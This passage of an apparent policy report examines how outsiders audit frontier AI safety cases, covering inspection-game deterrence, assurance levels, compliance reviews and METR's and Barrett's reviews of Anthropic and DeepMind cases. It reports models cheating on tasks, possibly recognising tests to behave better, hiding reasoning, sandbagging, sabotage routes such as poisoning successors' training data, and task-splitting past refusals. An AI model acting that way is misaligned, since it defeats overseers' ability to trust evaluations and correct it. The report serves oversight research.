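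Averaging confidence across sub-claims gives higher figures than adding up the doubts, but it can hide a serious weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an objection by Graydon and Holloway, who examined twelve methods of calculating confidence and found that every one could produce implausible results. In one type of example, 19 sub-claims have 99% confidence and one has 10%, yet the average is about 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that under Assurance 2.0 an assessor would have rejected the weak claim at the logical stage, before calculating anything. This is a good answer when someone has examined the whole case. When an outsider has only sampled an AI safety case, adding up the doubts is more useful, because a single very weak claim immediately uses up the total doubt allowed.

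### How low must the doubt be?

The 8% limit in the example was arbitrary, and for catastrophic risks it would probably be far too high. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a formula from international nuclear guidance that shows why. If P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, the overall risk is:

P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose a developer argues that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is one in ten million, the figure Buhl and colleagues use for illustration. Suppose also that the probability is one in 10,000 if the argument is wrong. With the 6.6% doubt that remained after three reviews, the overall yearly risk is about one in 150,000, roughly 67 times what the developer claimed. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

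The doubt would have to be 0.1% to keep that contribution to one in ten million. Judging by Barrett and colleagues' exercise, nobody can currently support such a figure for a frontier model. The developer can also make a more modest claim, or add safeguards that limit the damage if the argument is wrong, and either may achieve more than further checking of the same claims.

### How often to check a developer that might mislead

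The calculations so far leave out how the developer will respond to the prospect of a check. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model this response. In these games, an inspector with limited resources tries to verify that someone is obeying rules which that person has an incentive to break. Researchers have applied them to arms control, tax audits and fare dodging, among other things (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

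Suppose a developer gains g by misstating a claim. A check takes place with probability q and exposes the misstatement with probability d, so the overall chance of discovery is qd. Discovery wipes out the gain and brings a penalty F. On average, misstating the claim earns the developer (1 − qd)g − qdF, while honesty earns it nothing extra. Misstatement therefore does not pay if:

q ≥ g / (d(g + F))

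*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same condition for AI agents that report to one another, with an extra term for the cost of preparing a report. If the gain is 100 and the detection rate is 80%, the necessary rate of checking depends on the penalty as follows.

| Penalty F | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|
| 900 | 12.5% |
| 400 | 25% |
| 100 | 62.5% |
| 25 | 100% |
| 10 | 114%, which is impossible |

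If the penalty is heavy, occasional checks are enough. If the penalty is only 10, even checking everything fails to deter misstatements, because the reviewer overlooks one in five and the developer loses little on the other four. The penalty includes lost customers and delayed releases as well as any fine.

Work on nuclear smuggling comes to a similar conclusion. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight Through Detection and Retaliation* (Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis, 2011) models terrorists deciding whether to hide a bomb in a shipping container. The results suggest that the defender will probably need to inspect every container unless it can retaliate severely.

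A check before release is a stronger deterrent than an equally good check afterwards. The condition assumes that discovery cancels the gain, but a developer that has already sold access to the model for months may keep the money, in which case the condition becomes q ≥ g / (dF). With a penalty of 100, the required rate then rises from 62.5% to 125%, which is impossible.

Different claims can be audited at different rates. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor that sets a separate audit probability for each kind of report it might receive. With a penalty of 900, a claim needs an audit rate of about 31% if misstating it would earn the developer 300, and 12.5% if misstating it would earn 100. A claim that decides whether a model can be released would need one of the highest rates.

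If reviewers choose how often to check, they may respond to a higher penalty by checking less, which cancels its effect. Suppose each check costs the reviewer 4, and exposing a misstatement is worth 50 to it. With 80% detection, a check is worth the cost only if the developer misstates at least 10% of its claims. If both sides choose at the same time, the developer misstates exactly 10% in equilibrium. Raising the penalty from 400 to 900 lets the reviewer halve its checks, from 25% to 12.5%, and the developer still misstates 10%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and adds that later work has debated whether it holds when the game is repeated or has more players.

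The reviewer can solve this problem by committing to a rate of checking in advance, which game theorists call inspector leadership. If the developer knows that the reviewer will keep to that rate whatever happens, it has no reason to misstate anything. This is an argument for fixing the rate in a law or contract, so that a reviewer with a tight budget cannot quietly lower it.

A fixed number of checks is less effective than a fixed rate. In the game von Stengel analyses, the developer can count the inspector's visits. If a year has four releases, one check, and a penalty equal to the gain from misstating, his formula has the inspector check the first release with a probability of 20%. If the check is still unused, the probability rises to 25% for the second release, 33% for the third and 100% for the fourth. There is then a 60% chance that the check takes place before the fourth release,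 after which the developer can misstate without being checked until the year ends. Von Stengel finds that even when the inspector announces and commits to its strategy first, the inspected party obeys the rules only while inspections remain. Drawing lots separately for each release avoids this, because a check in January does not make one in June less likely.

The reviewer's incentives can also be wrong. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether an AI company has removed the influence of data it had to delete. The auditor tries to maximize its revenue from fines minus the cost of its audits. Such an auditor would not want full compliance, because it would then have costs but no revenue from fines.

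False accusations weaken deterrence somewhat, because an honest developer also risks the penalty. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games that allow for both false alarms and missed violations. If the reviewer wrongly accuses an honest developer in 5% of checks, the rate in the first row of the table rises from 12.5% to about 13.2%.

Penalties do not directly prevent honest mistakes. A developer that sincerely believes its tests showed the most the model can do will make the same claim whatever the penalty. Penalties might persuade it to test more carefully, but someone still has to look for the faults that nobody in the company has noticed.

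### Where would the probabilities come from?

Assessors would mostly have to estimate the doubts by judgement, and a calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious worries about how the rubber seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also write that the probabilities in one of their own examples were "plucked from the air".

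Practitioners share the suspicion. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) record a problem they call "confidence in confidence", which is whether an analyst can trust the assessed level of confidence. Reviewers who used Assurance 2.0 on a Google DeepMind safety case gave no point estimates, partly because the inputs were "highly subjective" (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

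Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose using language models to simulate a panel of experts who give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. This would improve on an unexplained number from the developer, because others could repeat the exercise and read the reasoning. But repeating an estimate does not make it accurate, and language models trained on similar texts may all be wrong in the same direction.

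It is better to vary uncertain numbers and see which decisions change. In the doubt budget above, if claim A starts at 5% instead of 10%, two reviews are enough to get below the limit. If it starts at 20%, four are needed. Claim A is the first to review in all three versions. So the budget is a fairly reliable guide to where to start, but much less reliable for deciding when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise think the relationships between the numbers matter more than their values.

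They also advise using such calculations mainly for less critical systems, according to Barrett and colleagues. A frontier model that might contribute to a catastrophe is a critical system, so the reviewer should still check the logic and look for defeaters in its most important claims, even when the calculated doubt is low.

### Shared blind spots

A second review helps only if it catches faults the first one missed. If two reviewers each catch 80% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. If they miss the same faults, together they still catch only 80%. Reviewers who have the same training, use the same standard tests and start from the developer's own list of dangers are likely to be closer to 80%.

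The same problem affects the formula for a clean review. An 80% detection rate is an average over many kinds of fault. If nobody knows how to make a model reveal an ability that it conceals during tests, the detection rate for that fault is close to zero, and a clean review barely reduces the doubt about it.

Barrett and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers whose task is to show that the safety case fails, so that their biases at least oppose the developer's. They cite an outside review that discovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

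### Measuring the reviewer with planted errors

All three calculations depend on the detection rate d, which is hard to judge from a reviewer's qualifications. It can be measured more directly by planting errors in a safety case and counting how many the reviewer finds. Software engineers have long used the same idea to estimate how many bugs their tests miss. In the biological example, a planted error might be a missing step in the list of hard steps, or a table that counts the model's refusals as failures. Whoever plants the errors must keep a record of them and remove them all before anyone relies on the safety case.

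A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of d. If a reviewer finds 16 out of 20, the best estimate is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Clean reviews of claims A, B and C would leave a total doubt of about 11% at the lower end of that range and about 4% at the upper end, so 20 planted errors are too few to show whether the doubt is under the 8% limit. If the reviewer finds 160 out of 200, the lower end rises to about 74%, which keeps the total doubt just under the limit. No single safety case could hold 200 planted errors, so reviewers would have to collect results over many cases or practise on invented ones.

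Repeat reviews can also be used to estimate d, using real faults. Suppose two reviewers examine the same case without consulting each other. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 80%, and the second found 8 of the first's 12, which suggests about 67%. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15 faults. Together the reviewers found 14 different faults, so probably about one remains.

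When two reviewers share blind spots, they overlook the same faults, so their findings agree more closely and this estimate makes both look better than they are. Planted errors can correct for this only when the person planting them thinks of faults that the reviewers would not. That person should therefore come from outside both the developer and the review team, and should include errors that caused trouble in earlier cases. Crude mistakes, such as figures that do not add up, would inflate the score and reveal little about whether the reviewer could spot a badly designed test.

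The tests that reviewers rely on also have detection rates. Bloomfield and Rushby use invented probabilities to model a team testing software. In their model, faulty software passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the standard for judging the results is unreliable. When the team first makes sure that the specification is clear enough to test against, the figure falls to 13%. For a language model, the equivalent would be to check how the developer scores answers before examining the scores, for example by giving the scoring system answers that experts know to be dangerous and counting how many it marks as harmless.

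## What levels of outside checking have been proposed for AI developers?

Existing proposals for outside checks on AI developers specify how long a reviewer should stay, what the reviewer should see and which methods to use, but they do not set a detection rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed scale. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from AAL-1, a few weeks spent on one system, to AAL-4, constant monitoring that rival governments could rely on. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is favourable, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

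### How an accurate audit can still mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about the part examined and still wrong about the company's overall risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. All four could occur in an audit of the invented company from the biological example, which offers a model on its website.

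Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only a developer's most visible system. Outside biologists might find that the public model gives an attacker no serious help, while a partner company is already using a less restricted preview version.

Configuration drift happens when the company changes something around the model. If it relaxes its filter for dangerous answers a week after the audit, the model is unchanged, but the auditors' result no longer describes what users can get from it.

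Safety can also be "non-compositional", meaning that safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole. A model may refuse to plan an attack in one conversation but answer ten harmless-looking questions from different accounts, and those answers can together make up the plan. Researchers have demonstrated this way of splitting up a harmful task, and companies have since found people using it.

The remaining error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. The company may protect its website well but keep a copy of the model on a poorly guarded server. A thief could then run the model without the filters that the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

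To avoid these errors, an auditor has to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use might reveal a large system that nobody mentioned, and interviews might show that staff routinely skip a step in the written procedure.

### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues give the costs below "with very high uncertainty". They gave the dates in January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

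| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

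At AAL-1, a small team or a single evaluation organisation tests one system from outside. The team sends requests to several versions of the model, reads the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and can switch off the input and output filters. It runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities and makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards. It also receives an organisation chart and written statements from the company, and interviews a few key staff.

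This is enough to find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The team would probably miss an ability that only skilled prompting reveals, a procedure that exists only on paper, or a system the company did not disclose. Most of the safety case remains unverified because the team relies on the company's word. In the biological example, the team could test what the model knows, but it would have to trust the company about the trial with volunteers and the release plan. It would conclude that it found no evidence of the danger in three weeks, which resembles an accountant's limited assurance. Under some professional standards, this work would not count as an audit.

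An AAL-2 auditor bases the conclusion mainly on direct evidence and verifies most or all aspects of the safety case. The auditor gets "gray-box" access, a partial view of the model's inner workings, and can remove every safeguard. The company also provides samples of its training and testing logs, part of the training data, and records of past incidents and decisions, and lets the auditor interview staff from several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, looks for signs that the model deliberately underperforms on them, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

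An auditor with this access can find negligence, selectively reported results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas it examines. It is still likely to miss sophisticated fraud, hidden training runs and problems outside the sample. Brundage and colleagues want accredited organisations to do this work, with specialist subcontractors where necessary and one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

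"Most or all" is a loose requirement, because the auditor could leave out a claim that the safety case depends on. An AAL-2 report would be much more useful if it listed the claims the safety case depends on and showed which ones the auditor had verified.

At AAL-3, auditors close this gap by directly verifying all material aspects of the safety case. Several accredited auditors work with the company for years. They have "white-box" access, which includes the model's internal numbers, and may examine any system or decision. They review training runs and releases as they happen, and use records of computing power to look for undeclared runs. Their certificates expire automatically when something material changes. An oversight body receives their unredacted reports, and someone other than the company pays the auditors.

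AAL-3 auditors would catch most concealment. They could still miss it if the company compromised the monitoring equipment, several parties colluded, or someone tampered with the chips before delivery. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would therefore not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

At AAL-4, the auditors assume that a well-funded company is actively trying to deceive them. If an assumption behind a key safety claim stops being true, they should find out before it leads to significant harm. Their methods include tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and taking apart a sample of chips to look for tampering. Several teams work with separate tools and information, which should reduce shared blind spots. The auditors should detect even small hidden training runs, but they might miss an entirely new method of evasion.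 Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 to verify, for example, an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards.

The scale describes the work an audit involves more precisely than the confidence it provides. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of problem that auditors can detect at each level, but not how often they would detect them. Planting errors for auditors to find could help measure this.

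Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the lower half of the scale, rely heavily on the company's honesty. They can expose mistakes but are much less likely to expose intentional deception. If a regulator is mainly worried that a developer might lie, making an AAL-2 audit longer would not solve the problem.

### Who should meet which level, and has anyone reached AAL-2?

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer meet at least AAL-1, and that the companies with the most advanced systems aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Beyond that, they explicitly leave open which level each company should meet. They suggest, as an example, that the most advanced group might include any company that, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. The paper's dozens of authors do not necessarily endorse every part of it.

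The expected date for AAL-2 has passed. There appears to be no published audit at that level and no revised version of the scale. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for pilot audits at the think tank AVERI, which aims to take such audits "from 0 to 1". Apollo Research's planned four months inside OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, but its four claims all concern subversion, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also look at the company's practices more broadly.

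The closest recent proposal is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in September 2026. It calls for outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, work continuously, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would cover at least the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, those agents' permissions and security controls, and whether the models behave as their developers intend. This checking would be more continuous than under AAL-2. But evaluators who covered only these areas would leave out much of the biological example, where the danger comes from a member of the public using the website.

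A shortage of auditors limits what any rule can require. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. They think the field could grow fast enough to provide the lower levels of checking broadly, but could not immediately provide the highest levels for every developer. Evaluation methods are also a constraint. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems that are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them.

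Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders currently measure what models do more often than they confirm particular claims, partly because companies rarely make claims specific enough to confirm. A developer could therefore make AAL-2 easier to carry out by writing a more precise safety case.

### GovAI's options for compliance reviews

A company can also ask an outsider to check whether it is following its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), another proposal led by GovAI, sets out three versions of such a review. The "Big Four" in the table are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

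| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
| Method | Grade the framework's commitments as written | Turn key commitments into a short list of checks | Turn the commitments into an extensive list of checks |
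| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The lists of checks make vague commitments testable. For example, a reviewer cannot easily grade a company's promise that its safety case will remain accurate after a model's release. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking that promise into items that are either in place or not, such as two named employees who monitor the case, a quarterly review of the threats, and a meeting about the case after each release. The reviewer would then test a random selection of the items.

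A minimalist review provides very little assurance. The reviewer would learn who is responsible for safety, probably without seeing any test results, and the company could continue as before whatever the reviewer found. Such a review would fall below AAL-1, where auditors at least test the model. Homewood and colleagues still consider it a realistic starting point, and think leading companies could also manage the more ambitious version in their first review.

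Even a comprehensive review leaves the safety argument largely unexamined. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance (whether the company follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework and its application reduce the risk enough). A company can therefore comply fully with a framework that promises little. An AAL-2 audit would go further if the auditor verified the argument as well as the evidence.

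### What developers say third parties are for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that the industry body's member companies use or are considering. It sets out three functions for outside assessors.

Outside assessors can check a developer's work by repeating tests, examining whether the tests measure the right thing, or reviewing the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision. For example, a hacking exercise might measure skill at puzzles rather than the ability to attack real systems. When assessors repeat tests, they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, matter greatly for safety, or fall close to a threshold.

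They can also use their own methods to look for weaknesses, including trying to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. The Frontier Model Forum calls this function robustness. The third function, supplementation, is providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A biologist who designs a test for the developer's internal use may improve the safety case but has not independently verified it.

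The Forum's account of confirmation includes a review of the whole safety argument, in which assessors look for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges that such a review covers only one point in time, and that safeguards may not work in practice as the documents describe. AAL-2 addresses that weakness by adding direct tests and staff interviews.

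The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous capability threshold, while a model close to or past a threshold might also need independent testing. This is a sensible way to distribute effort, but under the Forum's approach the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they check. The Forum also says that third parties should complement internal safety work, not replace it, and should receive only the minimum information necessary, with training data and model weights (the model's internal numbers) protected. An AAL-2 auditor would see part of the training data, and an AAL-3 auditor would see all of it and the weights too. Developers following the Forum's approach would therefore have to grant considerably more access to be audited at the upper levels.

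### What should trigger a higher level?

Any threshold will subject some low-risk companies to burdensome audits and leave some dangerous ones with a weak audit or none. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the early choices California faces in implementing its frontier AI law. A trigger for moving up a level must also be detectable by someone with only the lower level of access.

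**Training compute**, the amount of calculation used to train a model, gives regulators a precise number. Early rules counted the compute used in pre-training. Developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning and on letting a model calculate for longer before it answers, so a model can become more capable without more pre-training compute. A developer near the limit could shift work to those stages or build on a model that someone else has trained. Developers also report the figure themselves, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take it largely on trust. Auditors would not be able to detect a hidden training run until AAL-3.

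**Revenue** is easier to check because accountants already audit it. But it can double without any change in the model, and a rule based on it misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing on sale yet. A company could also keep its revenue low by selling through a partner or subsidiary, unless the rule counts the whole group's sales.

**Reaching a dangerous capability level** is the trigger most closely connected to the harm, but it misses dangers that nobody has defined a level for and abilities that the tests fail to reveal. Developers tend to set the levels and run the tests themselves, so they could set a level very high or test with clumsy prompts. An AAL-1 auditor's own tests would expose some of this. If a model hides an ability, though, the auditor may need AAL-2 access to discover it, so the model could stay at AAL-1 even though hiding the ability should have moved it up.

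**Closeness to the frontier** depends on what systems can do rather than what went into them. Brundage and colleagues use it to define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best. The size of this group depends on the speed of progress. If the best system scores 100 on a broad set of tests and the top score has been rising by 15 points a year, every system that scores at least 85 is in the group. If the top score has been rising by 3 points a year, a system needs at least 97. A model can also drop out because its rivals improve, even though it is as dangerous as before. A specialised biological model might never qualify, since it could do badly on general tests. A developer could also stay out by keeping its best model unreleased and submitting a weaker one for scoring.

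A trigger based on **internal use** would cover that unreleased model. It might apply the first time a company lets a model change important software without a person's approval. It would miss a model that is harmless inside the company but dangerous if released to the public. It is also easy to evade, because outsiders cannot normally see how a company uses its models, and the company could describe everyday use as an experiment. An AAL-1 auditor could not detect an undisclosed internal system, so this trigger needs either embedded evaluators or records of permissions that an outsider can inspect.

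**A serious incident** is strong evidence that the existing checks were not enough. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, and that the heads of leading AI companies then committed to evaluations by independent auditors. If outside checking increases only after an incident, the damage has already been done. A developer could also classify an incident as minor or avoid monitoring that would reveal one, and would be more tempted to if reporting it brought both bad publicity and a more expensive audit.

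Each trigger fails in a different way, so a rule could use several and apply when any one is met. Brundage and colleagues suggest this for dangerous specialised systems, and also consider letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. Compute and revenue would suit the AAL-1 minimum because they are simple to administer and companies can predict when they will apply. The AAL-1 auditor's findings could then determine which companies move to AAL-2, for example when a test score comes close to a dangerous level. A company's unexplained refusal to show how it uses its models internally should count too. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company denies access without good reason.

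The rule would still need a fixed review date for developers that set off none of the triggers. Homewood and colleagues favour annual reviews, but warn that staff may behave better when they know a review is coming. They see this as an advantage when the review coincides with a release, because careful behaviour matters most then.

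## What have outside reviews of AI safety cases checked and found?

Outside reviewers published at least four detailed reviews of AI developers' safety arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. METR reviewed three by Anthropic, and a team led by Stephen Barrett reviewed one by Google DeepMind. METR also published two investigations that did not start from a developer's argument. One assessed risk at four companies, and the other described how OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. All six show which faults outsiders can find and how much they still have to accept without checking.

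### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic (2025) published a report on whether its models, acting on their own, might contribute to a catastrophe, as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety policy. It judged this "sabotage risk" very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The report covers nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic also claimed more generally that the models were unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

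For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about its capabilities. The review lasted from 20 August to 28 October, but METR does not state how many hours it took.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm and briefly explain each one. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it knew of any reason why the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent. METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed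 one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

The checklist led to an important correction. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down without changing what it does. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers could not have found this error from the published text, and Anthropic apparently had not noticed it.

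METR also had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, which it could not directly verify. Those estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability. They were among the few redacted details that METR considered material to its assessment, so the public could not check them either. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own examples of bad behaviour, but dropped the idea because they were too unlike what the monitors are meant to detect.

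METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning that the issue would have made METR disagree with the conclusion. The final review has nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier draft had 17 minor and six significant issues, but METR also added some new ones, so the drop does not show exactly how many Anthropic fixed.

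Two of METR's three significant issues were that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals, and that it might recognise it was being tested, almost by instinct and without writing down its reasoning. If so, the lack of suspicious reasoning in the records would be weaker evidence than Anthropic assumed. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, which current models might be able to carry out if the company took no precautions. METR still considered the risk low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable, so a more capable model would need a different argument.

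### The Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026, Anthropic again concluded that sabotage risk was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests and had limited ability to reason secretly or carry out long plans.

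METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted report, which includes five passages that the public cannot see, as well as a draft internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR received the report on 11 February and sent back a draft review two weeks later.

This time METR had relevant test results of its own. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in five. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its software and how it detected cheating. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than planning a catastrophe, but Anthropic's tests had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, so METR thought the tests might have missed something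 worse.

METR also worried that the model could recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or what difference it made. METR rated the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the tests as "Uncertain". It agreed or mostly agreed with everything else, including the overall conclusion.

METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That kind of evidence is not available before a release, so METR would have had less reason to agree with the same report if it had reviewed it in time to inform the release decision.

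Private correspondence affected several of METR's findings. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for anything that might reward seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had looked over the unscanned tasks and thought they seemed no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor after receiving this and further information about the scans, though it had only Anthropic's description of the human check.

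Anthropic also told METR about flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR wrote a second version of its review. This version listed six significant issues, down from eight, and nine minor ones, down from 15. Anthropic had resolved two significant problems with its argument. The original report had focused on reinforcement learning as the source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training might also produce them, and it had not explained clearly enough what abilities sabotage would require.

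Most of the significant issues that remained in the March version would have taken new research to resolve. METR wanted, for example, direct measurements of how well the model can reason without revealing it. Anthropic sent back its revision six days after receiving the draft review, which was enough time to rewrite an argument but hardly enough to run and analyse major new experiments. The verdict on hidden goals stayed at "Uncertain". METR (2026) recommends reading the February version of its review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

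### A sound conclusion with inadequate support

METR's next review examined the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim but thought Anthropic's report did not establish it.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show the limits of its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so all 16 could have put the chance at 40% and still chosen that answer.

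METR also examined the questionnaire, which Anthropic had not published. Employees read in its introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out. A heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might have nudged employees towards answers that made the model look less capable.

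Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) explains that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

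METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and that this could already speed up progress dramatically. It also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for using AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

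The review ran from 6 March to 27 April, and METR published it in May. Besides the questionnaire, METR saw an internal review, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress, and summaries of the conversations with the five employees. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the employees, but it could not read the full conversations.

METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's original report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey, and prepared an updated review with one significant and one minor issue removed.

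If reviewers had been required to judge only whether the risk was low, this would have passed. But a developer that keeps drawing correct conclusions from inadequate evidence will eventually draw a wrong one. Reviewers should therefore give separate verdicts on whether the conclusion is true and whether the safety case supports it.

### Google DeepMind's case, read from outside

Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's published "scheming inability" case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the argument that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model could cause such harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities,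 which is enough to make it safe in this respect if both are necessary.

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They worked from public documents, using the Assurance 2.0 method. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers checked the logic, followed up the cited sources, worked out for themselves what routes could lead to severe harm, and wrote three counter-arguments. They did not repeat the tests, so they had to rely on the scores DeepMind reported.

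Some of Barrett and colleagues' main findings concern the wording of the claim. The safety case does not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers therefore had to adopt their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

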